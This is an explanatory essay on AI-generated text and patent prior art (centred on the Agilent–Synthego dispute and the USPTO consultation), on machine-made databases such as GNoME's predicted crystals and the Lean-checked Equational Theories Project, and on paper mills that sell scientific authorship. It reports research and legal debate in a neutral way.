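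### Picking the winning guess afterwards

Suppose somebody publishes a list of a million compounds and describes each one as a treatment for a certain cancer. A hundred of them work, but nobody knows which. A scientist who tested the list at random would need about 10,000 tests to find the first success. A drug company then does years of research, without using the list, and patents a compound that works. A competitor accused of infringement can now find that compound in the list in seconds, because the patent identifies it.

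In *Cutting the Gordian Knot of Prior-Art Enablement*, Crouch identifies this use of hindsight as the main danger of AI-generated disclosures. Nobody can tell the good guesses from the bad when they appear, but a challenger can do so easily once an inventor has done the work. Agilent said that Synthego had done this by hand when it worked backwards from the claims to four matching sequences. Agilent's lawyer, the law professor Mark Lemley, told the Federal Circuit that Pioneer had thrown everything at the wall.

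In its petition, Agilent gave an example much like the cancer list and claimed that it had already "played out in real life", though without AI. Agilent overstated the likeness, because Pioneer explained why its modifications should protect the guide, and the Board found that chemists would have expected them to work. A bare list contains no such explanation and is closer to the document that failed in Impax. Still, if the drug company claims the compound itself, Rasmusson suggests that the list could defeat the claim just by naming the compound, provided that a chemist could make it. The company would have a better chance with claims to a particular dose or method of treatment, which the list does not describe.

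Synthego called the argument about AI speculative. Its lawyers said that the Supreme Court should wait for a case that involved AI, and that the patent office and Congress were already studying the subject. Agilent Technologies answered that its questions did not depend on AI, and that the spread of generated text "merely underscores the stakes". Synthego was right that nobody had shown a generated text defeating a patent in this way. But the patent office had confirmed Agilent's legal premise two years earlier, when USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that the presumption did not currently depend on who or what had made a disclosure.

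Generated text may also become stronger prior art over time. The Board judged Pioneer's application by what chemists could do in December 2014, when Agilent first filed, not by what they could do when Pioneer wrote it. A vague machine-written description that would take years of experiments to carry out today might take a week with better tools in 2030, and it could then count against patents filed that year.

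### Obviousness and the skilled person

Even a text that fails the enablement test can contribute to a finding of obviousness. Under the patent office's manual, which the office quoted in its request for comments, a description of a device that doesn't work is prior art "for all that it teaches". Nine of Agilent's claims survived anticipation, but the Board found them obvious. They required particular chemical groups that Pioneer's application did not mention, and the Board combined the application with two scientific articles that described those groups.

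Obviousness is harder to prove than anticipation in one respect, because the challenger must show that a skilled person had a reason to combine the documents and reasonably expected success. Generated text that recommends everything gives little reason to expect any one suggestion to work. A commenter on Crouch's article made much the same point in reply to another, who thought an anticipating document would remain strong evidence of obviousness even if the law required proof that what it described worked.

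The Board gave weight to the fact that several research groups had independently suggested the same modifications, which implied that skilled people expected them to work. A thousand documents from one language model might look like the same kind of agreement. If a court counted them as independent opinions, the repetition would make an invention seem obvious even though nobody in the field had thought of it.

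AI could also make more inventions obvious by making the skilled person more capable. Courts would then have to decide whether this imaginary person has access to AI. The request for comments describes differing opinions from earlier consultations. Some people said that a machine isn't a "person" and doesn't change the standard. A panellist at a 2022 meeting thought the standard should rise where AI use is common. In 2023, some commenters wanted the office to treat AI's contribution to an invention as obvious, either always or unless the applicant could show otherwise. AUTM, an association of university technology managers, said that using AI should not make an invention more likely to be obvious.

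### The patent office's questions

The office published its request on 30 April 2024 without taking a position, and gave the public three months to answer 15 questions. It asked whether the statute requires prior art to have a human author, whether people who submit a document they know to be AI-generated should have to say so, and how made-up facts in such a document should affect its status. It also asked when the volume of generated text might block patents unfairly or make relevant documents impossible to find. Other questions concerned the skilled person, including which AI tools the office should assume that person uses.

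In *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), the Intellectual Property Owners Association, which has more than 125 member companies, argued that existing law was adequate and that Congress should not amend the Patent Act. It saw no need for a duty to label AI-generated documents, since applicants must already disclose anything they know that bears on whether they deserve a patent. But it wanted the patent office to teach examiners that text produced by statistical methods without human oversight is more likely to be unworkable, and that applicants can sometimes overcome such text just by pointing out its obvious defects.

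The Intellectual Property Owners Association proposed that assessments of the skilled person look at the tools people in the field commonly used when the applicant filed. An examiner who relied on an AI model to show obviousness would have to prove that the model was trained on nothing from after that date. This safeguard is sensible because later training data may include the patent itself or articles about it, but it would be hard to meet when a developer does not publish its training data.

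Two companies with seats on the association's board went further in their own comments, which Agilent quoted to the Supreme Court. Novartis said that lists of theoretical compounds, genetic sequences or antibodies should not invalidate patents if they were speculative or did not work. IBM, which once championed defensive publication, said that examiners should not presume that a printed publication is enabling, whoever or whatever wrote it. The American Intellectual Property Law Association worried about the burden on applicants of having to disprove large numbers of documents. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, asked whether "prior art flooding" with wholly automatic text should count as disclosure.

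Agilent told the Court that innovators had "loudly and uniformly" identified the presumption as a serious problem. The comments Agilent selected support that, but the Intellectual Property Owners Association was content to keep the presumption and wanted examiners to be careful with it. Judging by the briefs, the consultation had not produced guidance on prior art by early 2026. In February Synthego cited the request for comments as a reason to let the office act first, and in March Agilent still referred to "whatever future guidance" an agency might consider.

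### Patent applications written by machines

Unlike a text on an obscure website, a published patent application goes straight into the databases that examiners search. According to Crouch, applications publish automatically 18 months after filing, whatever their technical merit. US law generally counts a published application by another inventor as prior art from its filing date. The publication number of Pioneer's application dates from 2015, after Agilent's first filing, but the application counted as prior art because Pioneer had filed it a few months before Agilent filed.

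An application written with a language model may therefore affect other inventors even if it never becomes a patent. If the applicant abandons it after publication, it remains prior art permanently. Prophetic examples are legal in US applications as long as they have a reasonable basis in what the applicant knows. Applicants are supposed to write them in the future or conditional tense so that readers can tell them from real experiments. If a language model described an imaginary experiment in the past tense, readers would lose that signal, and an inexperienced applicant might not notice the error.

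Many people begin with a provisional application, a cheaper first filing that secures a filing date for a year. Patent offices in the United States and Australia don't publish provisional applications, and the text normally becomes public only if the applicant later files a full application that relies on it. A rise in provisional applications from people without lawyers may mean more work for patent offices and more disappointed inventors, but it adds much less to the prior art than the number of filings suggests. Total filings are also a poor guide, since they include work by experienced attorneys, by language models and much that mixes the two.

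Fees and paperwork limit this route. Anyone who wanted to block patents with a million descriptions could publish them online for far less than the cost of filing a million applications. The greater risk from machine-written applications is accidental blocking by people who want a patent and file plausible descriptions of things they have never built.

### The European rule

The Intellectual Property Owners Association said it was not yet clear whether other countries' laws dealt with these problems effectively. European law handles at least one of them more simply. Under the European Patent Convention, a description belongs to the prior art only if a skilled person could have carried it out using the document and common general knowledge. The European Patent Office has applied this rule to chemistry since the 1980s. A document that names a compound and the steps for making it does not disclose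 the compound if chemists could not obtain the starting materials.

A document that fails the European test can't be used to show that an invention lacks novelty or, in principle, that it is obvious, whereas an American examiner may still use whatever it teaches to show obviousness. This gives European applicants somewhat more protection against documents that confidently describe things that don't work. It helps them less against a correct guess that a skilled person could carry out, because the European test also depends on whether the instructions work, and the author need not have tried them. Anyone who argues that a published document doesn't work will also usually have to support that argument.

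### Proposals for reform

Examiner training, the mildest proposal, requires no legislation and would help applicants whose claims are rejected because of plainly defective texts. It would do little about plausible texts, which language models increasingly write. It also would not bind the courts, as Agilent pointed out when Synthego suggested waiting for the patent office.

Novartis would exclude speculative or unworkable text from the prior art that can invalidate a patent. The difficulty is deciding who must prove that a text is unworkable, which is also the issue in the dispute over the presumption. Removing the presumption only for machine-written documents, as Yordy proposes, would give publishers who want to block patents a reason to hide their use of AI. IBM's proposal to drop the presumption for all publications that examiners cite avoids that problem, but it would put examiners in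 a hard position because they can't run experiments or question a document's authors.

Crouch suggests treating examination and litigation differently. Examiners need the presumption, and an applicant can answer a mistaken rejection by amending the claims or arguing back. In a dispute over a granted patent, the challenger usually has the money to gather evidence, and the owner can no longer easily change the claims. The presumption would remain for issued patents cited as prior art, because examiners have already checked them for enablement. This is the most carefully targeted proposal, but it would not relieve applicants of the burden that worried the American Intellectual Property Law Association. Another reader of Crouch's article pointed out that patent owners often have the best evidence, since they know how hard it was to make the invention work.

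Agilent's proposal to end the presumption that printed publications are enabling, in all challenges to granted patents, faces the same objection about evidence and another about expense. Synthego said that every challenger would have to pay experts to prove that even the most ordinary parts of every document were workable. Courts have worried about this since 2003. The cost might be smaller than Synthego suggested, because the two sides often agree that a document is enabling, and a court could ask for proof only when they disagree. The present rule already works roughly like that. The main change would be that when neither side had good evidence, the tribunal would have to rule for the patent owner.

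The most far-reaching proposal would require proof that the earlier invention worked. Synthego argued that a company could then take a modification others had already recommended, run the first experiment and claim the whole field. The requirement would also weaken honest defensive publications, many of which describe inventions that nobody has built.

A narrower version would apply only when the claim itself requires something to work, as Agilent's did. The challenger would have to show that the matching example from the earlier document actually performs the claimed function. That would have been easy in this case, because a chemist could make a guide in about a day, and testing the two untested sequences might have settled much of the argument. For a cancer drug, the same requirement could mean a clinical trial. Few challengers could afford one, so a patent on a treatment might survive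 even though somebody else had already described the treatment correctly.

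## Machine-made databases: predicted crystals and computer-checked algebra

Entries in machine-made databases, like the inventions in patent disputes, vary greatly in how hard they are to test, and a wrong entry does little harm if it is easy to check. In 2023 Google DeepMind published hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals, but nobody can be sure that any of them exists until someone makes it in a laboratory. In 2024 and 2025 volunteers working with the mathematician Terence Tao settled 22 million small questions in algebra, and a computer program checked the proofs.

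### How GNoME finds crystals

Batteries, solar panels and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, solids whose atoms repeat in a regular pattern. The main record of such crystals, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), holds more than 320,000 structures, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). In its announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), DeepMind credited its software, GNoME, with 2.2 million new crystals.

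GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023), works in rounds. A program proposes candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or by placing the atoms of a chosen formula at random. A neural network then estimates each candidate's energy and discards the unpromising ones. The team checked the rest with density functional theory (DFT), a slower calculation that approximates the quantum mechanics of the electrons. They added the results to the training data to improve the network for the next round. Over six rounds, the network's average error fell from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt (eV) per atom. When the network was given candidates' full structures, the share of its picks that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. The last figure measures agreement with DFT, not how often a laboratory would succeed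 in making the crystals.

### The convex hull test

In GNoME, a crystal is stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by regrouping into other compounds. Suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, with an energy of −0.40 eV per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. On a plot of energy against the share of B atoms, a straight line from pure A to AB gives the energy of every mixture of the two, and at 25% B it passes through −0.20 eV per atom.

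Suppose a program proposes a new compound, A3B, which is 25% B. If its DFT energy is −0.15, it fails, because the same atoms would have a lower energy as a mixture of A and AB. If its energy is −0.25, it lies below the line between A and AB and passes. The convex hull, which is the lowest set of connected lines, then runs through A3B.

Then somebody finds A2B at −0.36. The line from pure A to A2B passes through −0.27 at 25% B, so A3B, still at −0.25, is now 0.02 above the hull and no longer counts as stable. This is why GNoME has two headline numbers. Its 2.2 million structures were stable when compared with the crystals in earlier databases, and 381,000 remained on the hull after they were also compared with each other. GNoME also displaced from the hull at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expect later discoveries to displace some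 of theirs.

The stability margins are often smaller than the errors in the calculation. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites a test on 646 reactions in which the version of DFT behind GNoME's labels was off by 0.07 eV per atom on average. The public release has since grown to 554,054 entries, partly because DeepMind now includes crystals up to 0.001 eV above the hull. DeepMind also published energies from a more elaborate version of DFT for 139,541 GNoME crystals, most of them among these entries, and about 13% of the crystals are unstable under that version. Aduru found that the disagreement varied greatly with chemistry, at 4% for one group of four-element metal alloys and 31% for a group of four-element oxides containing metals such as iron or nickel. These percentages measure only disagreement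 between the two methods, and experiments are needed to settle which one is right.

### Order, disorder and temperature

DFT calculations of this kind treat a crystal as if it were at absolute zero, with every position assigned to one element. Chemists usually make inorganic crystals at many hundreds of degrees, where two similar elements tend to share positions at random because random arrangements far outnumber ordered ones. Crystallographers call this disorder. When two elements share a set of positions equally at 1,000 °C, disorder lowers the free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature, by about 0.08 eV per shared position. An ordered arrangement must be lower in energy than the disordered one by at least that much to be stable.

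Elements with nearly identical chemistry, such as terbium and samarium, gain very little stability from occupying separate positions in a crystal. A predicted crystal that separates them this way will therefore probably never form, and a chemist who tried to make it might instead get a variant of a long-known material.

Even a crystal that really is stable can be hard to make, because the ingredients may react to form something else first or the right temperature may be hard to find. Merchant and colleagues listed disorder, atomic vibrations, competing crystal forms and the difficulty of synthesis as open problems.

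### Checking the list by eye

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri searched the database for new materials and found few they considered credible. For *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), they read 250 entries in a public selection, analysed the symmetry of all 384,870 entries then in the full list, and traced ten random entries by hand.

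Some entries are chemically strange. TbSmF30 contains so much fluorine that some of it forms separate F2 molecules within the crystal, which happens in no known fluoride. About 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute amounts, and another 23,500 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these entries make up 11% of the list.

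The most common fault was giving similar elements separate positions in a crystal when they would probably mix. One random entry combined hafnium, zirconium, niobium, iridium and nitrogen in an apparently new pattern. Hafnium and zirconium are almost interchangeable, and niobium would probably mix with them too, so the entry reduces to a zirconium–iridium nitride that chemists described in 1967. Cheetham and Seshadri found a known parent structure in the ICSD for all ten random entries. Ten is a small sample, but if only 70% of the database had such parents, the chance of finding them for all ten would be less than 3%.

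Cheetham and Seshadri's symmetry count, which covers the whole list, supports the same conclusion. Placing similar atoms on separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types in GNoME, which make up about a third of all entries, lack a centre of symmetry, while only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one. They still thought that the method produced credible overall compositions, and they expected some of the entries to be new. Their main advice was to build in chemists' knowledge, beginning with which elements are chemically very similar.

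More recent estimates support them. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) estimates that 80 to 84% of GNoME entries are likely to be disordered, against 25 to 31% for the Materials Project, an older public database on which GNoME was trained. This is partly because GNoME favours crystals with four or five elements, which are more prone to disorder. But among three-element compounds, GNoME's share was still 59 to 65%, against 35 to 39% for Alexandria, another large database of calculated crystals. These figures are also predictions, so they show a tendency but can't identify which entries are wrong.

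In automated comparisons, the same database looks almost entirely new. *Probing the limits of materials design via a comprehensive crystal database* (2026) merged GNoME's entries into a collection of 14.6 million structures from 55 sources, and a structural matching program found only 3.3% of GNoME's entries elsewhere in the collection. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compared 5,000 public GNoME entries with 81,531 formulas recorded in the ICSD since 1980 and found no formula in common. However, DeepMind had selected those 5,000 entries and did not fully explain how.

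Both results can be right, because a program that compares exact formulas or exact positions counts an ordered variant of a known alloy as new, and a chemist does not. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the chemist's judgement by searching for disordered parents. The search found them for only 0.73% of a GNoME sample, but manual inspection found many more, which suggests that the databases are missing many disordered crystals. Until these are added, automated novelty tests will count too many crystals as new.

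### A-Lab's forty-one compounds

On the day the GNoME paper appeared, Nature also published results from A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley. Robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. An algorithm used the pattern to determine whether the target compound had formed and, if it hadn't, changed the recipe. The targets came from the Materials Project, and Berkeley Lab said GNoME's calculations had also contributed to the test. In 17 days, A-Lab made 41 supposedly new compounds out of 58 attempted (71%), Chemistry World reported.

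Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious objections on the social network X soon afterwards. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then proposed a fuller analysis. The resulting paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), examines all 43 products, including partial successes and two that needed human help. It identifies at least one error in 35 of the 36 that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes. In 24 cases the predicted compound was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and the data gave no evidence that the atoms were ordered. In 18 the model fitted the X-ray pattern so badly that the fit proved little.

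An ordered crystal usually scatters X-rays at some angles where a disordered version does not. For one target, Mg3NiO4, the predicted order should have produced a peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak and closely matched a mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides that chemists have studied for years. Five other products appeared to be relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

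A-Lab's team conceded part of this in a 2026 correction to the original paper. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (*Author Correction*) explained that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". After rechecking the X-ray data by hand, they maintained that the platform had identified 36 of 40 compounds correctly, with four inconclusive. They dropped one more compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis. The corrected count, 36 of 57, includes products that were partly disordered versions of their targets, so it does not contradict Leeman and colleagues on novelty. The two groups still disagree about how well A-Lab identified its products.

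A-Lab's robots finished in 17 days, while the critique took a little over three months to appear and the correction took more than two years. Even if A-Lab interpreted every result correctly, it would need about 300 years at its original pace to attempt all 381,000 crystals that GNoME predicted to be stable.

### How many of the predictions exist

Merchant and colleagues found that 736 of GNoME's structures matched crystals that other laboratories had made independently. This is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, since GNoME's candidates came from databases frozen in 2021. But the matches are about 0.2% of the 381,000. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) identified seventeen more entries in the enlarged release that the ICSD listed as recently synthesised. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so these low counts are weak evidence of how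 many could exist.

To estimate that, chemists have to choose predicted compounds before they know the results, then try to make them. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test by a University of Florida team. The team chose 34 three-element compounds from the Materials Project, Alexandria and a third database, OQMD. All were on or near the hull and supposedly unreported. The team melted the elements together with an electric arc, then heated many of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C. They did not test GNoME's entries, but the three databases rely on the same kind of calculation.

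Only three of the 34, GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si, formed a predicted, ordered structure that nobody had reported before. A fourth, YCoSi3, formed a new ordered structure that differed from the predicted one. Ten formed disordered versions of the predicted structure, and eleven separated into several substances. Three were known compounds, which the team discovered only after a more thorough literature search. As a filter, the databases had a precision of about 9% in this test. The team used only one synthesis method, and some of the failures might form under other conditions.

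Other laboratories' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe a group that concentrated on one well-understood chemical family and made 15 of the 16 predicted compounds it attempted. Another group tried 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. Knowledge of the chemistry seems to help a great deal, as Cheetham and Seshadri also argued.

Further calculation can remove weak candidates more cheaply than trying to make them in a furnace. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) rescreened 894 compounds from another automated search. After removing duplicates, recalculating the convex hulls and checking that the crystals were stable under atomic vibrations, 109 remained. Aduru notes that the rescreening left out 142 rare-earth compounds on which the calculations were unreliable, so the reduction somewhat exaggerates the error rate.

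Language models can now run such searches themselves. *Material Discovery Bench*, from the company Discovered Materials, tested seven models on finding materials for computer chips. The best model found an average of four candidates per run that passed the computational checks. Only one candidate across all seven models had a plausible route to synthesis.

### Whether a listed crystal can block a patent

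A GNoME entry gives a crystal's formula and structure but not a way to make it. In In re Hoeksema (1968), an American appeals court held that naming a compound does not put it in the public's possession if nobody at the time knew how to make it or could easily have worked it out. In In re Wiggins (1973), the same court treated a list of compounds as mere speculation where its publishers had tried and failed to make them. An inventor who finds a difficult route to a GNoME crystal therefore has a good argument for a patent on it, but would have to raise that argument because prior art is presumed to be enabling. The argument would be much weaker for a compound like ZrPt5Si, which forms when a laboratory melts its three elements together and reheats the product. A patent on a new use for the crystal would be safer, since its database entry rarely includes a suggested use.

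### Crystals as training data

GNoME's calculations can be useful even when the crystals they describe will never exist. To find a candidate's energy, DFT moves the atoms step by step until the forces on them vanish, and each step records the energy and forces for one arrangement. Merchant and colleagues used these records to train a second kind of model, an interatomic potential, which predicts the forces between atoms and can simulate a material far faster than DFT. They tested it on 623 compositions absent from its training data, predicting which would let ions move through easily, as a solid-state battery requires. Accuracy improved steadily as the training set grew.

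An impossible crystal is a valid example for this purpose because the forces in it obey the same physics. Errors in the method are more worrying. GNoME follows a convention that adjusts the calculation for certain metals, such as iron, only when the compound contains oxygen or fluorine. Aduru cites a paper by Warford, Thiemann and Csányi, who argue that this puts two incompatible sets of energies into one dataset. A model trained on both would learn a jump that does not exist in nature, and adding more entries made the same way would not remove it.

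### Twenty-two million implications

Claims in algebra take far less work to test than predicted crystals, which have to be made in a furnace. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, and the operation need not follow any particular rules. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law, under which x combined with y equals y combined with x. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that Tao launched in September 2024. Its participants took all 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether a magma that obeys the first must also obey the second. That makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions.

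Some answers are a single line. For example, if a law requires every combination to give the same result, then x combined with y equals y combined with x, so the commutative law follows.

A single counterexample is enough to show that one law does not imply another. The game of rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law, which says that moving the brackets never changes the result. The operation returns the winner, or the shared choice in a draw. The order of the players does not matter, so the commutative law holds. But (rock with paper) with scissors gives scissors, while rock with (paper with scissors) gives rock, so the associative law fails. Finding a counterexample may take ingenuity or a long search, but anyone can check this one from a table of nine results.

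More than fifty contributors shared the work with software. A search through small magmas found 524 tables that refuted about 13.6 million implications. Automated theorem provers, programs that look for proofs, found a set of true implications from which the others follow. If law 1 implies law 2 and law 2 implies law 3, then law 1 implies law 3 without a separate proof, so only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof. Standard techniques all failed on about two dozen false implications, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of formal proof to refute. The project finished on 14 April 2025. A variant restricted to finite magmas still has two open cases, which mirror each other.

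### Why the origin of a proof stops mattering

Earlier online collaborations in mathematics relied on moderators who read each contribution, but nobody could read 22 million. The organisers instead asked for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows by an allowed rule from results the kernel has already accepted. The check is the same whether a professor, an amateur or a machine wrote the proof, even if they found it by guessing.

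The proof checker's kernel accepts practically no faulty proofs, so submitting a million of them would waste computing time without making the accepted collection less reliable. Predicted crystals, however, have to be checked in the laboratory, and the density functional theory (DFT) calculations used to screen them beforehand let many false candidates through.

Bugs in a kernel are rare but possible, and Lean also allows some shortcuts around it. Bolan and colleagues banned the shortcuts, partly in case an AI tool found a way to exploit one, and checked the proofs again with separate software, including an independently written checker. Contributors formalised 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones in Lean, and ordinary programs outside Lean worked out the rest from these.

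### What people still have to check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as typed, but it can't check whether that statement is the one the contributor meant. If a contributor wrote the associative law with the brackets in the same place on both sides, every magma would obey it, and Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. Only a person who knows the mathematics would notice the mistake. The Equational Theories Project faced an easy version of this problem because its laws are short and all follow one pattern. Research papers often build on dozens of specialised definitions, and a mistake in any of them can make the final theorem meaningless.

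A correct result may also be unimportant. The largest group of equivalent laws in the project contains 1,496 laws that hold only in magmas with a single element, and there is little to say about those magmas. Bolan and colleagues pick out a few interesting discoveries, such as a new family of magmas whose finite members all seem to have n² or 2n² elements for some whole number n. Researchers have also tried to test automated provers on the complete map, and *Rózsa* (2026), a paper on computer-checked reasoning about equations, cites several of these attempts.

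A shared library of proofs needs maintainers even when software checks every proof. In the Equational Theories Project, they reviewed contributions that the proof checker, Lean, had already accepted, chose definitions, helped contributors who were stuck, and rewrote fragile proofs that might fail after a Lean update. Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers, because reviews suffered and poor early decisions became hard to undo. The team built its own theory of free magmas before noticing that Lean's main library, Mathlib, already had one, and by then replacing the team's version would have taken more work than it was worth. The proofs were still correct, but the project had to keep maintaining the duplicate code.

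## Paper mills: organised production of fraudulent papers

Paper mills make money by selling authorship and arranging publication. They exploit the trust of reviewers, who usually see only the text and figures of a cancer paper, for example, and have to trust that somebody did the experiment. The Equational Theories Project could accept proofs from strangers because software checked every step, but most of science has no comparable check.

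Most buyers are researchers and doctors whose employers count their publications. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2021) traces the Russian trade to rules from 2011 and 2012 that rewarded papers in international journals. In China, the mills have worked mainly in medicine, where practising doctors needed papers for promotion.

### The business before language models

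Abalkina studied a Moscow company called International Publisher, which began listing papers on a public website in December 2018. Customers could choose a topic, a place in the author list, the rank of the journal and a publication date. Places cost between 180 and 5,000 euros, and first authorship cost the most. The company offered about 2,000 papers in nearly three years. If every place sold, they would have brought in some $6.5 million, or about $3,250 a paper.

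The company usually sold some of the author places before anyone had written the paper, and it seems to have recruited writers through job sites in Ukraine. It guaranteed publication, and said that it agreed publication dates with editors and owned some journals itself. A few of its offers listed the journal's editor as a co-author. The company also approached established scientists who had written good papers, sold the remaining author places and shared the proceeds with them. In those cases the science might be sound even though the authorship was false.

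Abalkina searched for the titles in 1,009 offers and found 434 published papers that probably came from the company. A reporter's test purchase had already led to a paper in an education journal, based on a survey of students in the Russian city of Omsk. None of its authors lived or worked in the region or specialised in education.

Other mills sell authorship too. In *BuyTheBy*, a collection of 18,710 advertisements from seven businesses in seven countries, the median price was $788 for first authorship and $420 for fifth (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026). One Indian business in the collection also sold places as an inventor on patents, so the trade extends to prior art. Mills sell citations and help with visas as well, the researcher Yagmur Ozturk told Berroir (2026) in *Si les éditeurs ne font rien, ils seront bientôt débordés*.

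Many of these offers lead to real publications. For *Opening Pandora's box* (Pirelli, 2026), Ozturk and three colleagues collected more than 4,000 titles and topics from over 200 social media channels. They had expected to find about a hundred offers. They matched 2,062 of these titles and topics to papers in the conference proceedings of the IEEE, a large engineering association. At the worst-affected conference, 23.5% of the papers had been offered for sale.

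### What language models made cheaper

Mills used templates long before chatbots existed. A writer could take a finished paper, replace one gene or cancer with another and keep most of the sentences. Copied text can set off plagiarism software, so some papers contain rewordings such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Researchers search for these "tortured phrases" to find fraudulent papers. A language model makes both techniques unnecessary because it can write a fluent new text every time.

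Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling towards zero. That is probably true of the text, but a mill also has to find customers and get its papers accepted. According to an investigation cited in *BuyTheBy*, one mill offered an editor $3,000 per accepted paper. At the median prices in the collection, selling five author places on a paper brings in about $3,014. A mill that pays such bribes must charge much more than these prices, and free text would save it only a small part of its expenses.

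The advertised prices don't show an obvious effect of AI either. The Indian business more than halved its price for first authorship of a textbook between June and December 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. Its prices for IEEE conference papers rose twice in one month in mid-2024. The collection of prices is too small and unsystematic to establish whether AI affected them.

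AI has at least made it easier for paper mills to advertise. Journalists from Novaator, part of the Estonian broadcaster ERR, found mills promoting themselves on Facebook with AI-generated posters, according to Daily Baltic's *Paper mills offered research paper authorship for up to $800* (2026). The journalists contacted seven providers on WhatsApp and received offers within half an hour.

### Tracing editors, images and journals

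The most detailed study of the trade as a whole is Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*. The team combined journal and article data from the databases Web of Science, Scopus, MEDLINE and OpenAlex with 47,387 records of withdrawn papers from Retraction Watch and comments on 105,325 articles from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. It also merged lists of suspected mill papers compiled by experts who look for unexpected similarities between articles. The merged list contains 32,786 papers, though few of them come with proof of a sale.

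The journal PLOS ONE publishes the name of the editor who handled each article, so the team could check whether some editors accepted bad papers unusually often. PLOS ONE had published 276,956 articles and retracted 702, or about one in 400. For each of 18,329 editors, the team compared the number of retractions with the number expected by chance, given the years in which the editor worked. It also corrected for the false positives that come from testing thousands of people.

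Twenty-two editors had too many retractions for chance to explain, and 33 had accepted too many articles that later drew comments on PubPeer. Richardson and colleagues added people who regularly sent their own papers to these editors, which made a group of 45. The 45 made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. At ten journals owned by the publisher Hindawi, 53 editors had also accepted an improbable number of articles that were later withdrawn.

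The 30.2% figure partly reflects the method, since the team selected most of these people for their bad records. A journal that investigates one editor may also retract that editor's papers in a batch. Stronger evidence of cooperation comes from one cluster of editors in four countries, who sent most of their own submissions to each other between 2020 and 2023. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles these editors accepted, with nearly identical notices. The data can't show whether mills paid the editors or they were doing each other favours.

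Richardson and colleagues linked articles that PubPeer users had found to share an image. The resulting network contained 2,213 articles joined by 4,188 duplications, in 20 separate clusters, the largest with 622 articles. Two papers on different experiments can't honestly contain the same result, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles. Within nearly every subgroup, the papers appeared around the same time and with the same few publishers, which suggests that mills work from a stock of images and place papers in batches.

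Some businesses act as brokers between paper producers and publishers. The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Of the 188 journals listed over the years, 17 were suspected hijacked journals, which are once legitimate titles that a mill now controls. In each of five listed journals that were checked closely, between 34% and 98.7% of the articles were off topic. For example, a journal about HIV care had published an article on roasting hazelnuts.

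The usual sanction against such a journal is deindexing, or removal from databases such as Scopus. Many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals, so a deindexed journal loses its value to buyers. Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 Scopus journals that ARDA listed in 2020, or a third, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. But in May 2021 ARDA dropped a group of deindexed journals from its website and then added new ones, a practice that Richardson and colleagues call journal hopping.

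Paper mills affect some fields much more than others. Six closely related areas of RNA biology had similar correction rates, between about 1.5% and 2.5% of papers, but their retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for CRISPR-Cas9 to around 4% for long non-coding RNAs and for microRNAs in cancer. If honest mistakes caused most retractions, the retraction rates should have been closer together.

### Growth before chatbots

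According to Richardson and colleagues, the number of suspected mill papers has been doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 3.3 years for retracted papers, 3.6 years for papers with PubPeer comments and 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole. If these trends held for five years, suspected mill papers would increase tenfold and the literature by about 26%. Mill papers can't keep growing at this rate for long, because their number would increase a thousandfold in 15 years.

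AI can't be the only cause of this growth, which began well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The team's projection starts in 2020, and 97.7% of the papers in its image network date from 2021 or earlier. Language models may have increased production since then, but the 1.5-year doubling time is not evidence that they did.

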